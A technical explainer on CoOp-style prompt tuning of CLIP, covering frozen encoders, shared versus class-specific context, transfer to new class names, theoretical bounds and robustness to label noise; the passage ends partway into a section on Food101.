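# Prompt tuning of CLIP with frozen encoders and fixed class names

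## How CLIP classifies with text, and what CoOp trains

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picking the one that fits best. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement stressed that users only have to supply the category names to apply it to a new task. But the wording around the names affects accuracy, and finding good wording by hand is slow. Prompt tuning avoids this manual search by replacing the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors of numbers and adjusting those vectors on a small set of labelled images, while the rest of CLIP and the class names stay fixed.

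Context Optimization (CoOp) introduced prompt tuning for CLIP in 2021. Later methods are more accurate, but CoOp remains the usual starting point, and *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (Tonoy, Ghiasvand et al., 2026) still treats it as the canonical method. Because CoOp doesn't change the class names, a user can add a class after training by typing its name. The tuned prompt may not work well for the new class, and much of the later research is about this problem.

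### CLIP's classification rule

CLIP has two networks, called encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length, so the two can be compared. The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer.

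*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts. For each batch, the model computes the similarity of every image to every text, and a contrastive loss rewards high similarity for the true pairs and low similarity for the mismatched ones. In effect, the model learns to match each image to its own text among those in the batch, and vice versa. Classifying an image is nearly the same task, with a list of class names in place of the batch's texts.

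The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Write f for the image vector and wᵢ for the text vector of class i. CLIP multiplies each cosine by a scale s and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(s · cos(f, wᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(f, wⱼ))

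The model learned s during pre-training, with a cap of 100. Many papers write the same rule with a temperature τ = 1/s.

Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a cat". At a scale of 100, the scores are 30 and 25. The odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so "dog" gets a probability of about 99.3%. Without the scale, the same cosines would give 51% and 49%. Small differences in angle therefore decide most classifications, so a prompt that turns the text vectors slightly can change many of them.

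A usage example in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository has similar numbers. It compares a figure explaining CLIP with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", which get probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. These probabilities correspond to a cosine for "a diagram" that is only about 0.055 higher than the one for "a dog".

An ordinary image classifier learns one weight vector per class from labelled pictures, starting from random values. CLIP's text encoder instead generates these vectors from the class names, so the list of classes can change at any time. This also makes "zero-shot CLIP" possible, meaning CLIP with hand-written prompts and no training on the task.

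Prompt tuning acts on the input to the text encoder. CLIP splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 49,152. It looks up a word vector for each token, 512 numbers long in most of the models here, and adds a marker at each end of the sequence. The sequence can be at most 77 tokens long, including the markers. Inside the transformer, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the output at the end marker can depend on the complete text. A final linear projection turns that output into the text's vector.

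### What CoOp trains

Small changes to the wording of a hand-written prompt can noticeably change CLIP's accuracy. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CoOp, reports that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. On other datasets, accuracy improved when the prompt included a hint about the subject, such as "texture" or "satellite photo". Finding such phrases takes trial and error on labelled images, and people can test only the phrases they think of.

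CoOp gives the text encoder a prompt of this form instead:

`[V]1 [V]2 ... [V]M [CLASS]`

Each [V] is a context token, a vector of the same size as a word vector, and [CLASS] stands for the ordinary word vectors for the class name. The number of context tokens, M, is a setting, usually 4 or 16. In the standard version, all classes share the same context tokens.

1. The image encoder turns each labelled image in the batch into a vector f.
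2. The current context tokens go in front of every class name, and the text encoder turns each of these prompts into a class vector wᵢ.
3. CLIP's softmax rule gives a probability for every class. The cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, measures the error.
4. Backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each number in the context tokens, and the optimiser moves those numbers a little way downhill.

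Backpropagation in the fourth step has to go through the text encoder, because the context tokens are part of its input and the loss is computed from its output. Freezing the encoder keeps its weights at their pre-trained values but doesn't stop gradients from passing through it to the context tokens. The image encoder needs no gradients, because nothing that CoOp trains feeds into it.

For a single image, the gradient with respect to a shared context token v is

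∂L/∂v = s · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∂cos(f, wᵢ)/∂v

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the dog and cat example, if the picture does show a dog, the loss is 0.007 and the factors pᵢ − yᵢ are about −0.007 and 0.007, so the image barely moves the tokens. If it shows a cat, the loss is 5.0 and the factors are about 0.993 for "dog" and −0.993 for "cat". Training then pushes hard to bring the cat prompt closer to the image and the dog prompt further away. But both prompts contain the same context tokens. The sum runs over all classes, and one set of vectors has to suit every name at once.

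Zhou and colleagues had some evidence that training through the text encoder is worth the extra computation. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, CoOp reached 62.95% accuracy, while training a bias term added to the text encoder's output reached 60.93%. They attributed the difference to gradients carrying more useful information when they pass through the encoder. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how many numbers they train.

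CoOp also has a version that puts the class name in the middle, with half the context tokens before it and half after. The later tokens can then add a description or learn to act as a full stop that ends the sentence early. Each token in the text encoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the encoder processes the tokens before the name identically for every class, while its output for the tokens after the name can vary with the name. The name's position hardly affected accuracy in practice, with both versions averaging 73.4% over 11 datasets when using 16 context tokens.

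In the original tests, four tokens with small random starting values and four that began as the word vectors of "a photo of a" both averaged 72.65%. These tests covered only classes that had appeared in training. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) introduced CoCoOp, a successor that adjusts the context to each image. They also tested classes absent from training, and on those classes, starting from real words scored higher. For this reason, most later work on new classes begins from "a photo of a".

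The trained vectors are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest vocabulary word to each one. For OxfordPets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the list included "fluffy" and "paw", but most of the words had no visible connection to the task, and the sequences made no sense as phrases. The nearest word may be a poor guide to a vector's meaning, because training can move the vector to a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

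In the remaining variant, class-specific context, each class has its own M context tokens, so "dog" and "cat" no longer share them.

### How many numbers this involves

With word vectors of width 512, the counts for a task of 1,000 classes are:

| What training adjusts | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 shared context tokens | 4 × 512 | 2,048 |
| 16 shared context tokens | 16 × 512 | 8,192 |
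| One learned name vector per class | 1,000 × 512 | 512,000 |
| 16 class-specific context tokens per class | 1,000 × 16 × 512 | 8,192,000 |

Only the first two rows are independent of the number of classes. The width depends on the model. *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) gives a width of 768 for the larger ViT-L/14, so 16 shared tokens contain 12,288 numbers. Either total is tiny compared with the roughly 150 million parameters in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

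The third row is the method from *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (Parisot, Yang and McDonagh, 2023), which keeps "a photo of a" fixed and trains one word vector for each class in place of its name. This vector can make up for an ambiguous or overly technical name, but it can also fit mistakes in the training labels. *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that fixed class names help prevent this.

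Even 8,192 trained numbers seem to be more than the task requires. Tonoy and colleagues treated the prompt as a table of 16 rows and 512 columns and forced it to be the product of two smaller tables, 16 × 4 and 4 × 512, which leaves 2,112 numbers to train. Across seven datasets, these restricted prompts matched or beat ordinary CoOp. Fixing the 16 × 4 table at random values reduced the count to 2,048 and lowered scores by at most a few tenths of a point. *Dual-Tuned Experts*, which uses prompt learning as a step in merging several fine-tuned models, tried between 1 and 64 context tokens and found that accuracy levelled off at around 16.

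### Adding a class after training

Suppose someone has tuned a shared context on pictures of dogs and cats and now wants the model to recognise foxes. They type "fox", and CLIP looks up the word vectors for the name, puts the trained context tokens in front, and runs the sequence through the text encoder once to get a class vector. The softmax then runs over three classes. This requires no fox pictures and no further training. The vectors for "dog" and "cat" do not change, so those two classes keep the same order for any image, though "fox" may score higher than both. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) still handles new classes this way.

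Class-specific context can't be extended to a new class in this way. If "dog" and "cat" were the training classes, each has its own 16 trained vectors, but "fox" has none. One could average the existing sets or use "a photo of a", but neither has been trained to compete with the tuned prompts of the old classes. Zhou and colleagues left class-specific context out of their 2022 experiments because they saw no straightforward way to transfer it to unseen classes.

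Learned name vectors are an intermediate case. Parisot and colleagues use them for the classes in the training data and ordinary word vectors for every other class. A new name therefore still works, but it doesn't benefit from the training because the hand-written context around it is unchanged.

### The few-shot results of 2021

CoOp made its name with very small training sets. The usual unit is the shot, one labelled training image per class, so that 16-shot training on ImageNet uses 16,000 images and 16-shot training on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in 10 categories, uses 160. Zhou and colleagues tested 11 datasets of objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, human actions, textures and satellite images. They trained with 1 to 16 shots, scored the result on the full test sets and averaged over three runs. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, 16 context tokens and the class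 name at the end, average accuracy was:

| Shots | Shared context | Class-specific context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 52.0% |
| 4 | 66.8% | 60.1% |
| 8 | 69.9% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 73.4% | 71.4% |

Hand-written prompts averaged 58.8% on the same datasets. Training with one shot barely improved on that, and training with 16 shots improved on it by about 15 points.

The gains varied widely across datasets. EuroSAT gained 46 points and the texture dataset DTD 21, while ImageNet gained 4.8 and OxfordPets about 1. Food101 lost between 2 and 3 points, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to wrong labels in its training images. Without EuroSAT, the average gain would be 11.5 points. The baseline also used only one hand-written prompt per dataset. On ImageNet, combining many hand-written prompts raised zero-shot CLIP's accuracy from 58.2% to 60.4%, nearly half of CoOp's gain there,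 without any training.

Class-specific context outperformed shared context on a few specialised datasets at 16 shots. On the aircraft dataset, where the classes are individual aircraft models, it scored 36.9% against 31.3% for shared context. On ImageNet it scored 54.6%, less than the hand-written prompt. That is roughly in line with the parameter count, since 8.2 million parameters had to be fitted with 16,000 images.

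Each of these tests used the same classes for training and testing. They showed that a few vectors could adapt CLIP to a known list of categories, but they did not cover class names added after training.

### Four meanings of "generalisation"

Papers on prompt tuning often claim that a method generalises, and the word covers at least four different questions.

To test whether the prompt works for new classes of the same kind, Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each dataset into two equal halves. They trained on the base classes and held back the new classes until the test. Some papers, including *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), write "novel" for "new". These classes are new to the prompt, but CLIP's pre-training data may include thousands of captioned pictures of the same things. The standard test scores the two halves separately, so CLIP compares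 an image from a new class only with the names of new classes. Choosing among all the names at once is harder, even for a model without tuning. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 69.3% on the base halves and 74.2% on the new halves, but 65.2% on all the classes together.

The common test of whether a tuned prompt works on other datasets is to train it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and apply it to ten other datasets. Both the class names and the type of image change, so it is hard to tell which one caused a loss of accuracy. Some of the classes are also familiar, since ImageNet contains many dog breeds and everyday objects that resemble those in OxfordPets and Caltech101. The CLIP paper used "zero-shot" mainly to refer to unseen datasets like these, whereas older computer vision research used the term for unseen categories.

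Tests of distribution shift measure whether accuracy holds up when the classes stay the same but the images look different. They usually take a prompt tuned on ImageNet photographs and apply it to sketches, paintings, deliberately difficult photographs, or a new sample collected in the same way as the original. CoOp did well on these tests from the start. However, the tests add no new class names, so they don't show whether fixed class names are useful for adding classes.

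These three questions can have different answers for the same method. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey with a separate table for each question, includes ProGrad, which uses zero-shot CLIP's predictions to restrict how training may change the prompt. In the survey's figures, ProGrad beats CoOp on new classes, 70.8% to 68.0%, but loses to it on new datasets, 62.7% to 63.9%.

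The softmax rule makes it hard for the model to tell when an image belongs to none of the listed classes, because the probabilities must add up to one over those classes. Accuracy does not measure this ability. In OpenAI's example with the explanatory figure, "a diagram" received a probability of 99.3%. If that text were removed and the image left unchanged, the same similarities would lead the model to label the figure "a dog", with a probability of 58%.

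## Theoretical arguments for why a shared prefix should transfer

Because of its form, a prompt tuned on dogs and cats also produces a class vector for "fox", or for any other name that fits within CLIP's 77-token limit. Theory only partly settles whether the vector for "fox" lies close to pictures of foxes.

### A classifier for every name

Write T for the frozen text encoder, V for the shared context tokens and c for the word vectors of a name. The class vector is

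w(c) = T(V, c)

After training fixes V, w depends only on c and can be computed for any name the encoder can process. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen image vectors, has one row of weights per training class, so it has no row for an unseen class such as foxes.

The argument has a gap because the training loss contains w(c) only for the names in the training set. Two prefixes could give the same vectors for "dog" and "cat" but very different ones for "fox", and both would fit the training images equally well. Jung and Lee (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge*, examined cases where tuned prompts failed and found that the text vectors of unseen classes had the wrong similarities to one another.

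Earlier research on recognising unseen classes had the same difficulty. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that detect attributes, such as a tail, and use them to identify new classes. An attribute detector trained on the seen classes may fail on the unseen ones, and without strong assumptions this error can be arbitrarily large, because there are no labelled images to limit it. The paper cites two extreme cases from Romera-Paredes and Torr: learning is trivial if nothing shifts between seen and unseen classes, and the worst-case error has no useful limit if the attribute vectors of the two groups are orthogonal. If the seen classes are dogs and cats, there is reason to hope for better than the worst case on foxes, which also have fur and four legs, but less reason on aeroplanes, which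 have much less in common with them.

Even perfect detectors can fail if the descriptions don't separate the classes. This happens in CLIP when two classes share a name. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. If both are named "crane", any shared prefix gives them identical vectors, so tuning the prefix cannot separate them.

### What a prefix can change inside the text encoder

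According to the CLIP paper, OpenAI used masked (causal) attention in the text encoder so that the encoder could start from a pre-trained language model or add language modelling as a training objective. Because of the mask, the encoder processes the prefix identically for every class. The prefix therefore affects "dog", "cat" and "fox" through the same vectors in each layer (12 in the base model).

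The encoder uses these vectors through attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average. For the end marker, a head gives every position j a positive weight eⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where q is a query vector computed from the end marker, kⱼ is a key vector computed from position j, and d is their length. It then averages the positions' value vectors with these weights. Let P be the total weight on the prefix, including the start marker, and R the total on the rest, which is the name and the end marker itself. With a = P/(P + R), the average splits into two parts:

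output = a · u(prefix) + (1 − a) · u(rest)

Here u is the weighted average of the value vectors within each group. In the first layer, the relative weights of the tokens within the name don't depend on the prefix. If "retriever" gets three times the weight of "golden", a prefix that takes 60% of the attention lowers both weights, but their ratio remains 3 to 1.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derived this result for prefix tuning, a method for language models that inserts trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Prefix tuning can do anything that trained input vectors can, so its limits also apply to CoOp's prompts.

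A small example shows what the formula means for classification. Take value vectors with two components, let u(prefix) be (2, 6), and suppose the names contribute the vectors in the second column:

| Class | u(rest) | a | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 0) | 0.5 | (3, 3) |
| cat | (0, 4) | 0.5 | (1, 5) |
| dog, with more attention on the prefix | (4, 0) | 0.75 | (2.5, 4.5) |
| fox | (3, 1) | 0.5 | (2.5, 3.5) |
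| fox, with more attention on the prefix | (3, 1) | 0.9 | (2.1, 5.5) |

In the first two rows, both classes move halfway towards the same point. The difference between them shrinks from (4, −4) to (2, −2) but keeps its direction. When "dog" has a = 0.75 and "cat" still has 0.5, the difference becomes (1.5, −0.5), which points in a different direction. So a prefix can change how the classes compare by pulling some names more strongly than others. It also pulls "fox" towards the same point, but training on dogs and cats doesn't control how strongly. At a = 0.5, the fox vector still lies between the other two classes. At 0.9, it is close to the prefix's vector and has lost most of what is specific to "fox".

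This limit applies to a single head. The base text encoder has eight heads per layer, each with its own a and its own u(prefix), and a non-linear network follows the attention in each layer. More importantly, the second layer receives states that the prefix has already shifted. Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers with nothing in between and a prefix of one token. Let tᵢ be the first layer's output at position i without the prefix, u the prefix's value vector, and H the frozen matrix that matches queries to keys. Up to a constant factor, the second layer's score between positions i and j, before the exponential, is

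aᵢaⱼ·uᵀHu + aⱼ(1 − aᵢ)·tᵢᵀHu + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ)·uᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)·tᵢᵀHtⱼ

Only the last term was there before, and the new terms can change the 3 to 1 ratio between "retriever" and "golden". But H is still the pre-trained matrix. Full fine-tuning could change H and so teach the model new ways of relating two words.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They trained one to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy, and then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and a prefix 0%. When the original training had included four tasks at random, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model, a prefix of ten vectors also learned to combine two familiar tasks, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. It failed at counting repeated numbers, which required something new. The number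 of trained parameters doesn't explain such failures. In a four-layer model, a low-rank update to the weights learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

These results suggest that a tuned prefix should transfer if it mostly selects something the text encoder can already do. For example, a prefix that makes the encoder read names as kinds of texture should also work for texture names outside the training set. Petrov and colleagues likewise expect prompts to leave pre-trained skills intact, but their evidence comes from toy language models, and they leave open how far it applies to large ones. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a prompt as evidence given to a Bayesian predictor and find that some target tasks cannot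 be achieved without changing the weights.

How tight the limits are depends on the length of the prefix. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) uses the same formula and observes that *a* tends to be large when the prefix is long relative to the input, and attention patterns then change more. CoOp meets this condition when it puts 16 context tokens before a name of one or two tokens. A longer prefix also lets u(prefix) move in more directions, one per token, although Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly used them.

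If a prompt can be any length, the limits on what it can make a model compute largely disappear. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a suitable prompt can make a single attention layer with random weights approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. The prompt works like a table of stored examples, and the layer averages the entries that best match the query. A closer approximation requires more prompt vectors, larger ones or a wider model. This flexibility doesn't help the case for transfer, since a table fitted to the training names may be wrong for all other names. The argument that a prefix preserves CLIP's knowledge depends on the prefix being short and fairly weak.

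### What each training image updates

A second argument for sharing is that every labelled image trains the shared context tokens, whatever its class. With 16 shots per class on ImageNet, 16,000 images determine the 2,048 numbers in four context tokens, or about eight images per number. A learned name vector, as in the method of Parisot and colleagues, has 512 numbers and depends mainly on the 16 images of its own class. Images of other classes usually have little effect on it, because the gradient for the name "dog" from a picture of a cat is proportional to the probability that the model gives to "dog", which is usually small.

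The advantage shrinks when there are few classes. The base half of EuroSAT has five classes, so the name vectors contain 2,560 numbers, only slightly more than the 2,048 in four shared tokens. The names also carry useful information before any training, since the CLIP paper found that a name alone is worth about four labelled images per class on average.

The difference is sharper for classes outside the training set. Training the name vectors of other classes leaves the fox vector unchanged, so it cannot affect a comparison among new classes. Parisot and colleagues used the same hand-engineered prompts before and after training the names of the base classes, and accuracy on new classes was 74.2% both times. CoOp scored 64.1%.

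A shared prefix can help or harm classes outside the training set. If training changes the context tokens by a small amount ΔV, the vector w(fox) changes by approximately J·ΔV, where J contains the derivatives of w(fox) with respect to those tokens. If "fox" and "dog" respond to the prefix in similar ways, a correction learned from dogs moves both vectors in similar directions. This is useful if the correction reflects something common to the whole task, such as all the pictures being satellite images, but harmful if it only separates the particular classes in the training set. The loss rewards both kinds of correction equally. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradient for fitting base classes opposed the gradient for staying near zero-shot CLIP in all eight cases measured.

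### PAC-Bayes bounds for prompts

Learning theory can give a numerical guarantee for a related case, in which the prompts consist of ordinary tokens. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on test error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n training images:

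test error ≤ training error + √[(C + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

C = −Σᵢ Σⱼ ln p(token j of class i's text, given the tokens before it)

The probabilities p come from the language model LLaMA-7B, which acts as the prior and gives the plausibility of each prompt before anyone looks at the images. C is small for a natural phrase and large for a strange string of tokens. The idea is that a plausible prompt that fits the training images well is less likely to do so by luck than one found by searching through many odd prompts.

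For hand-written ImageNet prompts, the training error was 24.3%, the test error 25.6% and the bound 31.9%. Treating all token sequences as equally likely gave a much looser bound of 44.8%. Bounds for deep networks are often above 100%, which makes them uninformative, so a gap of six points between the bound and the test error is unusually small.

The guarantee depends on a large training set, however. If n was the full 1.28 million ImageNet training images, the reported figures imply a C of about 14,800, or 15 per class. With the same prompts and CoOp's 16,000 images, the square-root term would grow from about 8 points to 68. Akinwande and colleagues also tried 20 images per class on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, where the bound was 63.7% and the actual test error was 36.7%. A linear probe had a lower test error, 19.8%, but its bound was far above 100%, so a better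 guarantee does not ensure better accuracy.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) tightened the bound for small datasets by first giving the language model a description of the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. In hate-speech classification, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had an error bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%.

Akinwande and colleagues chose a separate text for each class, so C grows with the number of classes. The same formula favours a shared prefix. If all tokens are treated as equally likely, each adds about 10.8 to C, so 16 shared tokens add 173. With 16,000 images and δ = 1%, the square root comes to about 8 points. Sixteen separate tokens for each of 1,000 classes would add 173,000 to C and raise the square root above 200 points. Class names fixed in advance add nothing. This supports sharing the prefix and fixing the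 names, but only for new images of the training classes.

CoOp's prefix consists of continuous vectors rather than vocabulary tokens, so the calculation no longer works. A prior spread over continuous values gives any exact vector a probability of zero, which makes C infinite. Rounding makes C finite, but at 16 bits each, the 8,192 numbers in 16 context tokens still bring it to about 91,000, and the square root is again well over 100 points. Akinwande and colleagues leave learned vectors out of their analysis because such vectors are harder to treat theoretically. The lack of a useful bound does not mean that the vectors overfit.

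The bound also assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, with the same classes. Choosing a prompt for photographs and testing it on sketches violates this assumption, as does choosing one for dogs and cats and testing it on foxes. Strictly, the image encoder also must not have been trained on the images used to choose the prompt, which nobody outside OpenAI can check because the company hasn't published CLIP's training data.

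A guarantee for new classes would need a sample of classes. According to Mazzetto and colleagues, Palatucci and colleagues obtained such a guarantee in 2009 for an attribute-based method by assuming, among other things, that the classes are random draws from a distribution. The sample size is then the number of classes, so extra pictures of the same classes don't increase it. ImageNet's base half would count as 500 observations and EuroSAT's as five. If we treat the error on each class as an independent observation, the formula above gives about 43 points for a shared prefix of 16 ordinary tokens with n = 500, and far more than 100 with n = 5.

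## Controlled experiments that also train the class names

CoOp keeps the class names fixed, but they enter the text encoder as word vectors, just like the context, so they could be trained too. Several groups have tried this with both encoders frozen. Comparing their results with CoOp's gives an idea of how much the fixed names contribute.

Training the names could cost four things:

| Possible loss | Evidence |
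|---|---|
| Resistance to wrong labels in the training set | Measured directly, with large effects |
| Improvements that carry over to classes without training images | Measured for training the names alone |
| Names with a readable meaning | Examined in examples, with mixed results |
| A context that suits ordinary, untrained names | Not measured |

### Wrong labels in the training set

Wu and colleagues took 16 training images per class and gave 12.5%, 25% or 50% of them a wrong label, picked at random from the other classes. They adapted a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder in six ways and averaged the results over four runs with different training images.

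Ordinary prompt tuning trained 16 shared context tokens. A second variant kept "A photo of a" and trained only the word vectors of the names, and a third trained context and names together. To see how much the frozen text encoder matters, they also trained the whole encoder with a hand-written prompt. Finally, they trained two linear classifiers on the image vectors, one starting from CLIP's text vectors and one from random values. Averaged over the seven datasets with results for every variant, accuracy was:

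| What training changes | No added noise | 12.5% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 72.9% | 68.5% | 65.4% | 57.9% |
| Names only | 72.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 43.3% |
| Context and names | 72.7% | 63.3% | 56.1% | 40.9% |
| Text encoder | 73.4% | 62.8% | 53.9% | 37.2% |
| Classifier, starting from text vectors | 72.1% | 62.8% | 54.0% | 37.5% |
| Classifier, starting from random values | 65.1% | 55.8% | 48.0% | 31.5% |

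Without added label noise, the first five variants are within 1.3 points of one another, so someone with reliable labels would have little reason to prefer one over another. With half the labels wrong, prompt tuning loses 15 points, training the names loses 29 and training the text encoder loses 36.

The averages hide some variation between datasets:

| Dataset | Context, no noise | Names, no noise | Both, no noise | Context, 50% wrong | Names, 50% wrong | Both, 50% wrong |
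|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 87.89% | 85.04% | 85.39% | 73.13% | 53.15% | 50.50% |
| Caltech101 | 90.65% | 89.13% | 89.21% | 70.13% | 48.64% | 45.92% |
| Food101 | 76.99% | 72.07% | 72.36% | 64.30% | 41.73% | 38.69% |
| DTD | 62.86% | 62.78% | 62.80% | 46.19% | 35.43% | 34.66% |
| UCF101 | 73.12% | 72.73% | 73.02% | 60.93% | 44.55% | 40.42% |
| Flowers102 | 91.71% | 93.47% | 93.93% | 71.80% | 61.79% | 59.52% |
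| FGVCAircraft | 27.13% | 30.84% | 32.28% | 19.05% | 17.63% | 16.76% |

Without added label noise, training the names lowers accuracy on pets, food and everyday objects, makes almost no difference on textures (DTD) and human actions (UCF101), and raises it on flowers and aircraft. This is probably because CLIP represents the word "beagle" much better than the designation of an aircraft model, so replacing the designation helps more. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the variants that train the names are still slightly more accurate on aircraft, but with half wrong, fixed names are more accurate on all seven datasets.

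Suppose a picture of a Persian cat is mislabelled "beagle". Training can move a trainable "beagle" name vector towards Persian cats with little effect on the other breeds. If only the context is trainable, any change that brings the beagle prompt closer to this picture also alters the prompts of the other 36 breeds, and the gradients from correctly labelled pictures of those breeds oppose the change.

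A fixed name also determines much of the class vector, whatever the context. When Wu and colleagues put untrained random vectors in front of the names, CLIP averaged 41% accuracy on OxfordPets, where guessing would give 2.7%. But accuracy varied a lot between random prompts, and it averaged only 3.4% on the aircraft dataset.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of fixing the names. Training the names also adds separate parameters for each class, and those alone could make wrong labels easier to fit. Wu and colleagues did not include class-specific context, which would help separate the two explanations because it has separate parameters for each class but keeps the names fixed.

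Prompt tuning's lead over a linear classifier is also less certain than the first table suggests, because the classifier's accuracy evidently depends a great deal on how it is trained. On Flowers102 with half the labels wrong, the randomly initialized classifier scored 37.7%, but a linear probe in a separate comparison in the same paper scored 68.9%. Prompt tuning scored 71.8%. On the aircraft dataset, the linear probe beat prompt tuning, 22.0% to 19.1%.

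Even prompt tuning isn't worthwhile at every noise level. Zero-shot CLIP averages 62.4% on the same seven datasets. Prompt tuning still beats this when a quarter of the labels are wrong, but does worse when half are. Training the class names does worse than zero-shot CLIP with a quarter of the labels wrong.

### How mislabelled images affect the gradients

Wu and colleagues attribute the robustness to smaller gradients from mislabelled images. To test this, they trained with half the labels wrong and, in each epoch, fed the model 64 correctly labelled and 64 mislabelled images. They computed each group's gradient with respect to the trained parameters and divided the length of the mislabelled group's gradient by the length of the correct group's. A ratio above one means that wrong labels influence training more than correct ones. The ratio was lower for prompt tuning than for a linear probe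 on all four datasets they tested.

They did not measure the ratio with trainable names, so the claim that fixed names in particular reduce these gradients is an inference from the accuracy results.

Other measurements seem to contradict the finding. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models*, found that mislabelled images produce unusually large gradients in prompt tuning. They looked at the gradient with respect to the class scores, before it passes back through the text encoder. For one image, the absolute values of this gradient add up to

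Σᵢ |pᵢ − yᵢ| = 2(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the label in the training set. If CLIP is sure that a picture shows a cat but the label says "dog", p is close to zero and the sum is close to its maximum of 2. Mislabelled Caltech101 images had values near 2 in the first epoch.

Both results can be right, because the two groups measured gradients at different points. Each mislabelled image may produce a large gradient at the class scores, but these gradients can partly cancel when they are combined at the shared context. The average of 64 equally long gradients is about an eighth as long as each one if their directions are unrelated, and just as long if they all point the same way. Gradients from correctly labelled images are more likely to point in similar directions than gradients from images with random wrong labels.

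If this explanation is right, systematic errors should do more harm than random ones, and they do. Li and colleagues compared random wrong labels with "pair-flip" noise, in which all the mislabelled images of a class get the same wrong label. They used nine datasets, a ViT-B/16 image encoder and the full training sets instead of 16 images per class. CoOp's accuracy averaged 72.7% with 60% of the labels wrong at random, but only 54.8% with 40% wrong under pair-flip noise. Zero-shot CLIP averaged between 62% and 63%.

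Wu and colleagues also tried less random noise, giving each mislabelled image the wrong class that zero-shot CLIP rated most likely. With half the labels wrong, prompt tuning scored 6.6 points lower on OxfordPets than with random errors, but at most 2.2 points lower on the other six datasets. Unlike pair flips, these CLIP-based errors may give images of the same class several different wrong labels.

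A different loss can limit the damage from wrong labels while the class names stay fixed. Li and colleagues apply the softmax twice before computing the cross-entropy. When CLIP assigns high probability to a class other than the label, the gradient approaches zero instead of its maximum, so the image has little effect on training. With 40% of labels flipped in pairs, this raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 79.3%. The drawback is that a correctly labeled image also has little effect when CLIP assigns high probability to the wrong class.

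Wu and colleagues used the tolerance for wrong labels to train on CLIP's own predictions. They labeled a set of images with zero-shot CLIP, picked 16 at random for each predicted class, and tuned the prompt with a loss that limits the influence of poorly fitting examples. Averaging the predictions of four such prompts raised accuracy across eight datasets from 61.8% to 64.6% without human labels. An earlier method that trained only on CLIP's most confident predictions reached 62.9%. Its labels were more often correct (93% against 83% on Caltech101), but its training images were less varied.

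### The dispute over Food101

Zhou and colleagues concluded from CoOp's poor accuracy on Food101 that the method is sensitive to wrong labels, though the training images also have unusually intense colours. Their conclusion seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding because the two papers use different baselines. On Food101 without added noise, prompt tuning scored 77.0%, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 77.3% but well above the 72.1% from training the class names.

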